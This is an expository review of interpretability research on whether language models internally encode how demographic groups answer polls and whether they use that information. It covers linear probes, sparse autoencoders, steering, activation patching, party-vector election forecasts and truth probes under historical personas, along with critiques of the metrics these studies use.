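Here πₖ is the share of the group that chose option k, and π̂ₖ is the predicted share. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If 70% of a group says yes and the prediction is 90%, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. If the prediction is 99%, the divergence is about 0.78. The error grows only from 20 to 29 percentage points, but the divergence becomes five times as large, because KL divergence heavily penalizes predicting a tiny share for an option many people chose.

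### Closer to the polls than the model's own answers

In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (2026), Jahanparast, Hong and Chang compared two ways of getting such a distribution from a model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B prompts that each named one of 22 US demographic groups and then asked a question. The questions covered a wide range of topics.

The first method takes the probabilities that the model gives to the answer letters as its next token. The second takes the activations x from the residual stream and applies a probe with one set of weights θₖ for each option:

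π̂ₖ = exp(θₖ·x) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ·x)

For a question with two options, the probe has only 8,192 weights, two for each of the 4,096 activations. The researchers trained it on human answers to some questions and tested it on others.

In Llama, the probe's KL divergence from the human answers was 66% lower than that of the model's output for two-option questions and 52% lower for three-option questions. The reductions were similar in Mistral, and were 82% and 71% in the chat-trained Vicuna. A non-linear probe did practically no better than the linear one.

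These are large improvements, but the error in percentage points falls by less than the KL divergence does, because KL divergence grows with the square of the error when errors are small. A 52–66% reduction in KL divergence corresponds to a reduction of very roughly 31–42% in the error measured in percentage points.

The probes improved quickly in the first half of the model and levelled off around layers 10 to 15 of 32. This is evidence that the activations contribute to the probes' accuracy, because the probes at every layer learned from the same human answers. If those answers were the only source of accuracy, the early probes would do as well as the later ones. But an early probe at the end of the prompt may have little information about the question, because attention heads haven't yet brought much information to that position. The improvement could therefore come from information about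 the question, the group, or both.

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on SubPOP, which reduced the gap between its predictions and human answers by up to 46%. Jahanparast and colleagues later found that their probes were competitive with fine-tuning and used nearly 300 times less computation.

### Is the answer lost in the unembedding?

Probes on the last layer did about as well as those on the best middle layer, so the information was still present just before the output. After the last layer, the model only rescales the vector and applies the unembedding. Jahanparast and colleagues therefore retrained only the unembedding, using survey answers. In Llama, the output's KL divergence fell by 61.8% for two-option questions and 46.4% for three-option questions, nearly as much as with the probe. They conclude that the unembedding is the source of the gap between the information inside the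 model and its answers.

This test is less independent of the probe than it seems. If u_A and u_B are the unembedding's vectors for the answer letters A and B, the model's preference for A over B is

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (u_A − u_B)·x

The probe's preference is (θ_A − θ_B)·x. This preference and the unembedding's output are both weighted sums of the same activations, so retraining the unembedding on survey answers is almost the same as fitting a second probe to the last layer. It would have been surprising if only one had worked. The experiment shows that a small change to the unembedding can correct the output, but not that the model had already computed the right percentages and the original unembedding distorted them.

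The output might also be poor for more ordinary reasons. If 70% of a group chooses A, a model that gives its best guess about a single member will choose A nearly every time, which is sensible for predicting one person's answer but doesn't show how the group is split. Letter probabilities can also understate what a model could express in other ways, for instance by writing out the percentages.

### Features for groups

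To trace the information further back, Jahanparast and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Theirs had 2,048 features for each layer, and at most 100 could be active at once. They trained it on the outputs of the attention heads at the tokens that name the group.

Some features in layers 10 to 16 were active almost exclusively for one group, with F1 scores close to 100%. But such a feature, like a probe for a stated background, may only identify the word "Protestant" and contain nothing about how Protestants answer polls.

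Sparse autoencoders can also miss information that matters. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used steering to show that information about an applicant's race could affect a model's credit decisions. Yet autoencoders at four layers revealed no features for race once the analysis controlled for income, credit score and similar facts. The information may be spread over many features, or these particular autoencoders may have failed to capture it. Either way, the lack of a clear feature for a group isn't evidence that the model ignores the group.

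### Steering from one group to another

Jahanparast and colleagues then tested whether their features affect the output. To steer a model from Protestant to atheist, they ran it on the Protestant prompt, switched off the features specific to Protestants, and switched on those specific to atheists at several times their normal strength. They scored the result with an improvement ratio:

1 − KL(model's answer for atheists, steered answer) / KL(model's answer for atheists, model's answer for Protestants)

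A score of 1 means the steered answer matches the one the model gives for the target group, and 0 means steering brought it no closer. The average over 17 pairs of groups was 0.44. Steering from people who hadn't finished high school to college graduates scored 0.94, and from incomes under $30,000 to incomes over $100,000 scored 0.89. Steering from Protestant to atheist worked better (0.63) than the reverse (0.37).

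So the features do have a causal effect, and this is one of the few experiments to test that for life stances. But it measured how closely steering matched the model's *own* answer for the other group, not the answer real members gave. Suppose 40% of atheists agree with a statement, while the model's answers are 10% for atheists and 80% for Protestants. Steering the Protestant answer to 10% would get a perfect score, while steering it to the true figure of 40% would get only 0.80. A model with a crude stereotype of atheists can therefore score very well on this measure.

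The researchers left out steering between ideologies because too few features were specific to one side. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that ideology is easy to decode. A feature that is active for both liberals and conservatives is not specific to either, but its strength can still differ enough for a probe to tell them apart.

### Election forecasts from party vectors

A probe trained on poll answers can learn from those answers, so it is hard to attribute its accuracy to the model. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, largely avoided this problem by predicting how groups vote without training on votes.

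They first trained a probe for each party on statements of its positions, taken from websites that help voters choose a party, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. On held-out statements the F1 scores were above 96%. The next step relies on how a feed-forward layer works. Its output is a sum of fixed *value vectors*, each multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

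Ball and colleagues selected the value vectors that pointed unusually far along or against a party's probe direction. They kept a vector only if reversing its contribution made the party's name less likely.

They then gave the models personas with an age, gender, education, income, job status, political orientation, and views on immigration and inequality, and asked which party each person would vote for. For each persona, they used the multipliers m on the selected vectors to score each party. They combined these scores over many personas to estimate, for example, the age profile of Labour voters. They made the same estimates from the models' output probabilities and checked which set was closer to a national election survey.

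The study covered seven models and recent elections in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The internal estimates often won, but far from always:

- Age, education and employment showed high win rates in the US and the UK, and weaker ones in New Zealand.
- Household income showed strong gains in Canada and mixed results in the US.
- For political orientation, the internal estimates did best in the UK and much less well in the Netherlands.
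- Views on immigration had low win rates in Germany but higher ones in New Zealand.

The advantage was usually larger in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. Putting the data on party positions in the prompt often produced worse forecasts than the internal method, so access to those data doesn't explain the gains.

Ball and colleagues suggest using the internal estimate when an attribute's predicted distribution is spread over many categories. But they derived this rule from cases where the internal estimate already performed better, so it may be better at predicting the size of a gain than whether there will be one.

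A method can also win while capturing little about how the parties' voters differ. The researchers sampled personas in the same proportions as the survey, so a method whose party scores barely varied with age would tend to give every party the age profile of the whole electorate. Suppose 30% of all voters are over 60, but only 22% of one party's voters are. If the model's output implies 5%, it is off by 17 points. Such a method would predict 30%, be off by only 8 points, and win. Comparing the results with the electorate's overall profile would show how many of the wins are of this kind.

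Some of the selected vectors also seem to reflect the first letters of a party's name instead of its politics. Ball and colleagues list the tokens that the selected vectors most promote in Qwen3-14B. For Kamala Harris they include "left", and for New Zealand's Labour Party "socialism". But for both the Liberal Party of Canada and Britain's Liberal Democrats they are fragments such as "raries" and "RARY", which complete "libraries" or "library" after "lib". For New Zealand's National Party they include "utilus" and "avigator", the ends of "Nautilus" and "Navigator". This probably happens because the selection keeps only vectors that make the name more probable.

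### Half the error, no knowledge of the groups

Both studies conclude that models contain more information about people's preferences than their answers reveal. This may well be right for opinions in general, but it doesn't follow that models contain more information about how groups *differ*, as a small example shows.

Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B answer yes to a question. The model's output is 90% yes for both groups, so it is wrong by 20 points for A and 60 points for B, an average of 40. One probe predicts 50% for both groups. This halves the average error to 20 points, even though the probe's prediction doesn't depend on the group. A second probe predicts 90% for A and 50% for B. Its average error is also 20 points, but it correctly predicts the 40-point difference between the groups.

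| Prediction | Group A | Group B | Average error | Average KL divergence | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 70% | 30% | – | – | 40 points |
| Model's output | 90% | 90% | 40 points | 0.59 | 0 |
| First probe | 50% | 50% | 20 points | 0.08 | 0 |
| Second probe | 90% | 50% | 20 points | 0.12 | 40 points |

The first probe improves on the output by 86% as measured by KL divergence, more than Jahanparast and colleagues' probes did in any of their three models. It also does better than the second probe, even though only the second has any information about the groups.

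Squared errors show where the improvement comes from, because they split into two parts:

mean squared error = (average of the two errors)² + (half the difference between them)²

With overestimates counted as positive, the model's errors are 20 and 60, which gives 40² + 20² = 2,000. The first probe's errors are −20 and 20, which gives 0² + 20² = 400. This probe removes all of the error in the overall level of agreement but none of the error in the difference between the groups. The second probe's errors are 20 and 20, which gives 20² + 0² = 400, all of it from error in the overall level.

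Jahanparast and colleagues' main comparison can't separate these two kinds of improvement because, as Robbani points out, it scores the prediction for each group only against that group's own answers. A group-blind baseline, which predicts without knowing which group the question is about, would provide the missing comparison. In the example, it would predict 50% for both groups and tie with the first probe. When Robbani added such a baseline to a similar experiment, it beat every probe.

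Studies of models' outputs can also include this kind of check. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions about people with a blind baseline. Using either demographic information or a person's earlier stances improved predictions over that baseline.

### What the probe learns from the polls

A correct prediction from a probe doesn't necessarily show that the model's activations contain information about how people answer, because the probe is trained on thousands of human answers, while the model's output is not fitted to them. If the activations contained no useful information about a question, the probe would do best by predicting the average split in its training data. That prediction could easily be more accurate than an output that puts 95% on one option, since large groups of Americans seldom agree that closely.

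Results from chat-trained models fit this explanation. Vicuna improved most in Jahanparast and colleagues' study, and instruction-trained models usually gained more in Ball and colleagues' study, which notes that such models tend to concentrate their probability on a few categories. An overconfident output leaves more room for improvement, whether or not the probe detects anything new. But overconfidence can't fully explain the gains, because when Robbani flattened a base model's output by a constant factor, the output got hardly any closer to the polls.

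Testing on held-out questions reduces what the probe can take from its training data but doesn't eliminate it. Santurkar and colleagues note that Pew's polls often overlap in subject, with questions about guns in more than one of them. A probe trained on one gun question may have learned roughly how people answer another. It still needs the activations to identify the new question as being about guns, but a simple text classifier might also be able to do that.

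The case for hidden knowledge is stronger for facts than for opinions. Ball and colleagues cite research in which classifiers trained on a model's internal states ranked correct answers above wrong ones about 40% better, on average, than methods based on the output. A classifier trained to detect correct answers to questions about France and Japan can't learn the capital of Peru from its labels, so if it identifies Lima, that information must have come from the model. A probe for opinions can learn typical human answers from its labels, and these predict new answers well, so its accuracy doesn't show that the information came from the model.

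Several comparisons would help show where a probe's accuracy comes from. Predicting the average training answer for every question measures how much comes from the polls alone, without the model. A text classifier trained on the same answers measures what the wording of the question adds. A probe trained on prompts that leave out the group measures what the model's internal processing of the question adds. A probe must outperform all three to provide good evidence that the model represents how a particular group thinks. The clearest test is whether the predicted differences between groups match the real ones.

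Probes can still be useful to a researcher who only wants better estimates, because it doesn't matter then whether the accuracy comes from the model or from the polls. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used probes on models that forecast events, and sorted questions by how widely the probed answers were spread. This reduced the number of generated tokens by 30–47% with no loss of accuracy. But a researcher can't tell from an accurate average of Protestants and atheists whether the model understands the two groups.

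## Whether the model uses the group identity it encodes

A model could contain accurate information about how Protestants and atheists differ and still give nearly the same survey answers for both. Robbani tested this by measuring both what Mistral-7B encodes about groups and how much its answers depend on it. The study separates three properties of this information:

- It is *readable* if a probe can predict a group's answers from the activations.
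- It is *faithfully arranged* if groups that answer polls alike also have similar activations.
- It is *used* if changing the identity inside the model changes its answers accordingly.

A model can encode a group identity without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

### Two tables of distances

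Robbani took 169 groups from 15 Pew polls. Each group combines two attributes, for example Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 30 to 49. The groups fall into six types, including age by party and race by religion. Every group had at least 30 respondents, and the median group had 132.

For each pair of groups of the same type, Robbani compared the real answers on up to 300 questions and averaged the differences, measured by Wasserstein distance. This is the average number of steps people in one group would have to move their answers for the two groups to match. If 10% of one group would have to move one step, say from "agree" to "strongly agree", the distance is 0.1. If they would have to move two steps, it is 0.2. For a yes-or-no question, the distance is the difference between the two groups' shares of "yes".

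Robbani then built a second kind of table from the model's activations, one for each of the 1,089 places in the model where Robbani recorded them. The prompts stated the two attributes without asking a survey question. Each table listed the distances between groups, based on the angles between their activations.

The *fidelity* of the model's map at a given place is the Spearman correlation between the survey table and the model table for that place. A fidelity of 1 means the model and the polls rank the pairs of groups in the same order, from most to least alike. This method trains no probe, so the result can't come from a probe that learned typical survey answers from its labels.

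### How well the map matches the polls

The best attention heads reached held-out fidelities of up to 0.63 for age by party and for education by income, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for race by religion. To get these held-out scores, Robbani chose the head using some of the prompt templates or groups and scored it on the others. In all six types, the best head also scored higher than the best of 1,024 heads typically would on shuffled data.

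Individual heads usually gave a better map than the residual stream. For religion by party, the best head's held-out fidelity was 0.50 to 0.52, while the best point in the residual stream reached only 0.26. A head's output has 128 numbers, against 4,096 in the residual stream, so Robbani also tried random 128-number summaries of the stream. These did little better than the full stream, so the heads' smaller size doesn't explain their advantage.

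Head 16 in layer 11 had significant fidelity in all six types, from 0.33 to 0.67. Robbani noticed it because it kept appearing among the ten best heads for different types, so its fidelity on the same data isn't fully independent evidence.

The map could also come from the wording of the prompts, which differ only in the words for the attributes. Groups with similar labels often have similar opinions. Robbani measured the similarity of these words with a small separate language model, and that similarity alone correlated with the survey distances at 0.21 to 0.64. After controlling for it, head 16 still had a fidelity of 0.35 to 0.59 in five types. For race by religion, fidelity fell to 0.23 and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. For education by income, it fell from 0.67 to 0.35, probably because the labels for income and schooling have an obvious order. A stronger measure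 of word similarity might explain more of the map.

Robbani found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B. Five of the six types passed the test against chance. The exception was race by religion, which also had the weakest map in Mistral. A head in layer 33 did what head 16 had done. Other researchers had trained two versions of this model further to simulate human behavior. Both had nearly the same map as the original, although one training stage used 10 billion tokens of behavioral data.

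All these figures describe prompts that contain only an identity. When Robbani added a survey question to the prompt, the map in Mistral became much less faithful in five of the six types. For education by income, fidelity fell from 0.67 to 0.10. In the sixth type, race by religion, it rose from 0.33 to 0.49. So the map seems to lose some of its accuracy when the model has to answer a question.

### Replacing the whole identity

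The simplest way to test whether the model uses the identity is to replace the entire identity in the prompt and compare the answers. Robbani measured how much closer this brought the model's answer to the new group's real answer. The model's total error was about 0.37, equivalent to 37 out of 100 respondents each moving their answer by one step. The swap reduced the error by about 0.004 on average, or less than 2%.

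In one example, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, while the model's answers for those groups differed by 1.7 points.

The 2% figure makes the model look somewhat worse than it is, because the total error includes mistakes that are the same for every group, which no swap could correct. It is fairer to compare the 0.004 with how much real groups differ. For age by party, a group's real answers are on average 0.133 away from the mean of the other groups, so 0.004 is still only about 3% of the difference.

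The measure also counts only movement towards the right answer. Suppose 60% of group B says yes, and the model predicts 50% for group A and 70% for group B. The swap moves the prediction by 20 points, but the gain is zero because both predictions miss B's figure by 10 points. A small gain therefore shows that identity barely improves the answers, but the answers may still change a lot.

Robbani repeated the test with the instruction-trained version of Mistral on another set of questions. The swap moved its answers by 3.9% of their error, compared with 3.2% for the base model on the same questions. The instruction-trained model was much less accurate, with an error of 0.66, but its small movements were more often in the right direction. In 64% of pairs, its answer for a group was closer to that group's real answer than to the other group's.

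### Copying an identity between prompts

Robbani then used activation patching to find where identity affects the answers. At first, copying one to three heads at the last token of the prompt had no effect. Robbani next copied all 32 heads of a layer at the token that states the identity, so that the change could affect every later token. The test used 12 pairs of groups for each type and 20 questions per pair, chosen because the two groups disagreed strongly on them.

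| Groups defined by | Fidelity of best head (held-out) | Fidelity of head 16 with a survey question in the prompt | Effect of identity swap (% of error, base model) | p-value for patching layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.23 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.11 |
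| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.24 | 9.2 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.49 | 1.2 | 0.27 |

Only race by ideology gave a clear result. If the patch did nothing, each pair's average shift would be as likely to point away from the target group as towards it. Robbani tried all 4,096 combinations of plus and minus signs for the 12 shifts, and only 0.2% produced a result as strong as the real one. The result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests at layers chosen in advance. When Robbani searched all 32 layers for the best one, no type passed the stricter test that such a search requires.

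The patch had a real but tiny effect. Swapping the whole identity had an effect of only 0.0176 on these questions, and the patch recovered 42% of that. The patch's effect was therefore about 0.007, which is like moving fewer than one respondent in 100 by one step.

Robbani concludes that how faithful a map is doesn't determine whether the model uses a group's identity, since the clearest pathway is in a type with one of the poorer maps. The two types with the best maps are good evidence that a faithful map is not sufficient for detectable use. The evidence that faithfulness and use are unrelated is much weaker, because there are only six types to compare, with 12 pairs in each.

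The types also combine two attributes, race and ideology. Their map may be poor because the model arranges racial groups badly, while the patch may work because "liberal" and "conservative" affect the answers. The model could then be using the accurate part of the map. Patching race and ideology separately would test this.

A patch in a single layer can also miss information that the model stores in several layers. This matters most for education by income, where swapping the full identity had its largest effect on the patching questions but no single-layer patch reproduced it. Patching two layers together hardly strengthened the result for age by party, and Robbani didn't try it for education by income. Robbani has so far run the patching only on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

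For race by religion, copying head 16 alone moved the answers away from the target group's real answers in all 12 pairs, compared with a randomly chosen head. To check whether any disturbance would do this, Robbani scrambled the order of the copied numbers. The answers then moved about twice as much, but in no consistent direction. The harm seems to come from the identity information itself, so a head with a significant map can be a bad place to steer.

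### Right on average, wrong on each question

Robbani also trained probes to predict the groups' answers and tested each one on a group left out of its training data. A probe on head 16 came 21–31% closer to the polls than the model's own answers. But a baseline that ignored the group's identity and predicted the average of the other groups' real answers to the same question did much better. For age by party, the error was 0.300 for the model's answers, 0.211 for a probe and 0.133 for the baseline.

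The probe's training data included other groups' answers to the same questions, so it could have reached 0.133 by identifying the question and predicting the average of those answers.

A second test measured how well the probes ranked the groups on a single question, for example from the most to the least in favor of a policy. The correlation with the real ranking was between −0.05 and 0.07 for head 16 and between 0.02 and 0.07 for the whole of layer 11. The model's own answers did at least as well, at 0.06 to 0.11. Sampling noise in the polls would limit even a perfect prediction to about 0.81 to 0.86, which is too high for noise alone to explain these results.

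The table uses three invented groups to show how a map with a fidelity of 0.6 can be so useless here. It lists the share of each group that says yes to each of three questions.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | A to B | A to C | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 80% | 70% | 30% | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Question 2 | 30% | 40% | 80% | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Question 3 | 50% | 80% | 60% | 30 | 10 | 20 |
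| Average distance | | | | 17 | 37 | 33 |

Suppose the model's map reproduces the average distances between groups perfectly. It places A near B and both far from C, which is right for the first two questions. But A is the most favorable group on question 1 and the least favorable on question 2, and the distances are the same on both, so the map doesn't show which groups are more favorable. On question 3, A is closest to C, so even the map's distances are wrong. Averaging over hundreds of questions hides such exceptions.

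To answer a question, the model has to combine the map with information about how that question divides the groups. Robbani's results suggest that Mistral mostly fails to do this. The probes may understate what is there, though, because they use the same weights for every question. Suppose the activations are a sum of a part q for the question and a part g for the group. The probe's prediction is then

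θ·(q + g) = θ·q + θ·g

Such a probe ranks the group with the largest θ·g first for every question, so it can't get both question 1 and question 2 right unless the activations already combine the group with the question. The model's later layers don't have this limit, but the model's own answers rank the groups almost as badly.

### Evidence from other models

Poonia and Jain also patched personas, but with factual questions instead of opinions. They told three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, to answer about 14,000 exam questions as personas that differed by a single word, such as "Asian student" and "good student". When one persona answered a question correctly and another answered it incorrectly, they copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one.

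The largest effects came from the first few feed-forward layers and from attention in the middle layers. In the first feed-forward layer, copying the activations at only the persona word had nearly as much effect as copying them at every position. In the smallest model, several middle-layer heads also attended unusually strongly to racial words.

The study and Robbani both find that a persona can influence answers through identifiable components, and that the effect is usually very small. Personas with negative labels such as "dumb" lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.0027 on average. In the smallest model, each comparison used just 71 to 300 of the 14,000 questions, because the personas seldom disagreed in the required way. The gains and losses also nearly cancelled out. For example, the "Asian student" was right where the "Indian student" was wrong on 164 questions,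 and the reverse happened on 149. Many of these were probably close calls, where any small change could switch the answer. The patching explains how the persona word switches those answers, but it doesn't show that the persona matters for the other 98% or more of questions.

Larger models may respond more strongly to a persona. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, asked eight models to distribute 1,000 imaginary members of a group among the answers to Pew questions. On a question about worry over bills, GPT-4o-mini shifted high earners' answers in the right direction but 2.5 times too far. On average, naming a party moved its answers by 13 percentage points, compared with 7 among real people. Rerunning the same prompt also changed the answers by about 12 points, so some of this movement is noise. Still, Robbani's finding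 that identity hardly matters doesn't hold for every model and way of asking.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos's main finding is that models given two attributes mostly use one. They recorded a model's errors for, say, Black respondents and for Republicans, then checked whether its errors for Black Republicans were closer to the sum of the two or to one alone. One alone was closer in 75–82% of cases, depending on the model. Calibration with GPT-4o-mini's answers suggests this rate would be about 40% for a model that fully combined both attributes and 84% for a model that always ignored one of them. In real groups, the effects of the two attributes came close to a simple sum.

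The models dropped race and religion more often than their real importance would justify. In GPT-4o-mini, this mainly affected minorities, since the model dropped "atheist", "Jewish" and "Black" far too often but kept "White", "Protestant" and "Catholic" too often. The bias against race and religion was also present in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, so it doesn't come mainly from training models to be inoffensive assistants. This bias fits Robbani's weak map for race by religion. But Rennard and Xypolopoulos studied only outputs, so their results don't show whether the models fail to encode the dropped attribute or encode it and give it little weight.

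A study of users suggests that a model can encode two identities without both having their full effect on its output. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared conversations that contained hints of a user's race, gender or age with matched neutral ones. At the end of each conversation, the model recommended five films. When a conversation hinted at two attributes, the change in activations reflected both, but the change in the recommendations was 28–38% smaller than the sum of the changes each attribute produced alone.

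With a single attribute, the size of the internal change often predicted how much the recommendations shifted. For hints that the user was Black, the correlation was positive in all five models and reached 0.85. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing the direction for race reduced the share of films associated with the user's race by 9 to 13 percentage points, while suppressing a random direction had almost no effect.

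This is much stronger evidence of use than Robbani found, but the model may not be using the user's identity. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, a conversation about Kwanzaa could lead the model to suggest films on related themes even if it doesn't represent the user as Black. The intervention that produced the reported reduction also did more than remove the direction. At the strength they used, it subtracted five times the component along that direction, which leaves a component four times as large as the original pointing the opposite way.

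### Why strong steering doesn't imply strong use

Steering experiments often report large effects from the same kinds of representation that seem to matter so little in Robbani's tests. These results need not conflict, because the effect of any small change along a direction is roughly

change in answer = sensitivity × change in activation

Suppose an answer shifts by 2 percentage points for every unit the activations move along some direction. If replacing "Protestant" with "atheist" in the prompt moves them by 0.1 units, the answer changes by 0.2 points. If a researcher steers the model by adding 10 units, the answer changes by 20 points. The steering result shows that the model *can* respond to the direction, and the swap measures how much that response affects answers in ordinary use.

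Many steering studies use large changes. Jahanparast and colleagues, for example, switched on group features at several times their normal strength. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered single attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B under a neutral prompt, and multiplied the added vector by 7.5. This increased the persona traits in the output, but it doesn't show how much those heads contribute when a prompt asks for the persona.

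When Robbani amplified the patch fivefold, the answers moved away from the target group's real answers in all three types tested. The formula holds only for small changes.

Whether the encoded identity persists through the layers may matter as well as how strong it is. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, suspected that the effect of a persona prompt fades from layer to layer. They found that the activations of 500 simulated people spread out in the middle layers and bunched together again in later ones. This could be because the identity fades, or because the later layers are settling on one of a few answers and many of the simulated people give the same one.

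The full method adds a vector for each attribute to the activations at every token to keep the identity present, along with random noise and a vector for one of five languages. In Llama 3.1, the KL divergence from the World Values Survey, an international poll, was 0.81 with a detailed persona prompt and 0.40 with the full method. Removing the attribute vectors from the full method raised the divergence to 0.67, so they contributed to the improvement.

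It is less clear that they made the simulated groups more accurate. Removing only the noise raised the divergence to 0.57, even though noise contains no information about any group. The score compares the pooled answers of 100 simulated people with the survey, so it can improve when the answers become more varied, even if the wrong people give them. The researchers also chose the layer for each attribute that brought the results closest to the survey.

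Even when a probe's direction affects the model's output, most of the features the probe reads may have no effect on it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break down a direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B into features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features flipped 13–27% of the answers, while removing the same number of features important only to the probe flipped 6%. A direction for "atheist" could similarly combine a few features that shape the answer with many that only identify the word.

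How much a model uses a persona may also depend on what it has to produce. In Malik and ElSherief's experiments, weakening the directions for an Indian persona removed most of the Indian cultural content from Llama's replies, so that content depended heavily on those directions. Robbani measured only the probabilities of answer letters, and a persona that barely affects those could still change an essay substantially.

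## What role-play changes in a model's representations of truth, morality and preference

A chatbot asked to write as Charles Darwin in 1882 may describe light as travelling through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether. Without the role, the same chatbot will state that no such medium exists. Internally, the model might represent the aether claim as true while it plays Darwin, or it might still represent the claim as false and, separately, as something Darwin would say.

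The main tool for telling these apart is a *truth probe*, a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. Researchers usually train it while the model plays no role, then apply it under a persona. If the readings stay the same, the model probably represents the facts separately from the persona's opinions. If the readings change to match the persona's views, the model may now represent different things as true, or the probe may have been measuring something other than truth, such as what the model is about to say.

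### Truthful authors and Alice's opinion

Joshi and colleagues proposed that models infer a truthful or untruthful persona from a question, treating truthfulness itself as a trait that authors share. In one experiment, they trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on truthful answers to most of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. On the remaining questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. The test questions were about unrelated facts, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, couldn't teach the model how weather differs from climate.

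They concluded that the training had brought out a truthful persona that Alpaca already contained. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a second collection of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small transformers on equations from invented authors, some of whom gave arithmetic symbols the wrong meaning, such as subtraction instead of addition. When the same authors were reliable for every symbol, a probe could predict whether the model's answer would be correct, even for symbols missing from the probe's training data. Prediction was harder when each author was reliable for a different set of symbols. So a general direction for truth may form because some authors are reliable about many things. If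 so, a model's representation of truth is connected to persona from the start, because it partly represents what a reliable kind of author would write.

A second early result concerned a character's opinion. *Contrast-consistent search*, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, tries to find what a model knows without any labelled examples. It completes each question with "yes" and with "no", and a probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. The method chooses the probe's weights to minimise, over all questions, the sum of

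[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is 0 if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is 0 if either probability is 0. A probe that detects the truth could satisfy both conditions, and the hope was that few other probes would.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the consistency and confidence terms of the contrast-consistent search loss equally well. Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether a film review is positive, and each prompt also mentions Alice's opinion of the review. Let p₊ and p₋ be the probe's outputs for the answers "positive" and "negative". If the probe outputs p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 whenever Alice thinks the review is positive, and the reverse whenever she doesn't, both terms are zero whatever the review says.

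When Farquhar and colleagues assigned Alice's opinions at random, the probes for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accurately predicted her opinion but not whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and so always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half the probes then predicted her wrong answers for those texts, although two other unsupervised methods still mostly found the right ones.

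Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the first result may instead have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion. A probe trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the correct answer could still be decoded alongside Alice's. They expect models to have features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, since such features help to predict text. However, Alice was only a character in the prompt, and the model was not asked to play her.

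### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested adopted personas directly. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Niccolò Machiavelli, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they had a language model write 240 false statements. Half were *era-believed* statements, which the person would have accepted, and half were *era-false* statements on similar topics, which the person would have rejected.

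Both sets of statements are false, so a truth probe should score both low. If the persona changes what the model represents as true, scores for the statements people believed in the persona's era should rise relative to the others. The truth probe was trained on 1,600 ordinary true and false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues presented each statement in the user's turn and took the reading at its last token.

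When given a detailed persona prompt and asked for its name, birthplace and era, Llama 3.3 70B answered in character every time. The probe's truth scores changed much less. In layer 56, the prompt raised the scores of era-believed statements by 0.86 relative to era-false ones, and the difference was positive for all 15 personas. These scores are log-odds, which the logistic function converts into probabilities. An increase of 0.86 would raise a probability of 10% to about 21%, so the claims that Darwin believed scored as less false than the others, but still as false.

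In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, Sturgeon and colleagues measured the effect on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The persona prompt produced a difference of only 0.033, and the difference was positive for nine of the 15 personas.

Part of the effect may have little to do with the particular person. In another test, instead of naming the persona, the researchers gave Llama a set of 32 questions and answers about the person's life. The difference between the two kinds of statement was 0.88, compared with 0.67 for facts from other personas' lives and 0.33 for general facts from Wikipedia. In Qwen, only the matching facts had a positive effect. The Llama figures need some caution because they are from layer 30, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that the truth probe was no better than chance in layers 24 to 30 on text in chat format.

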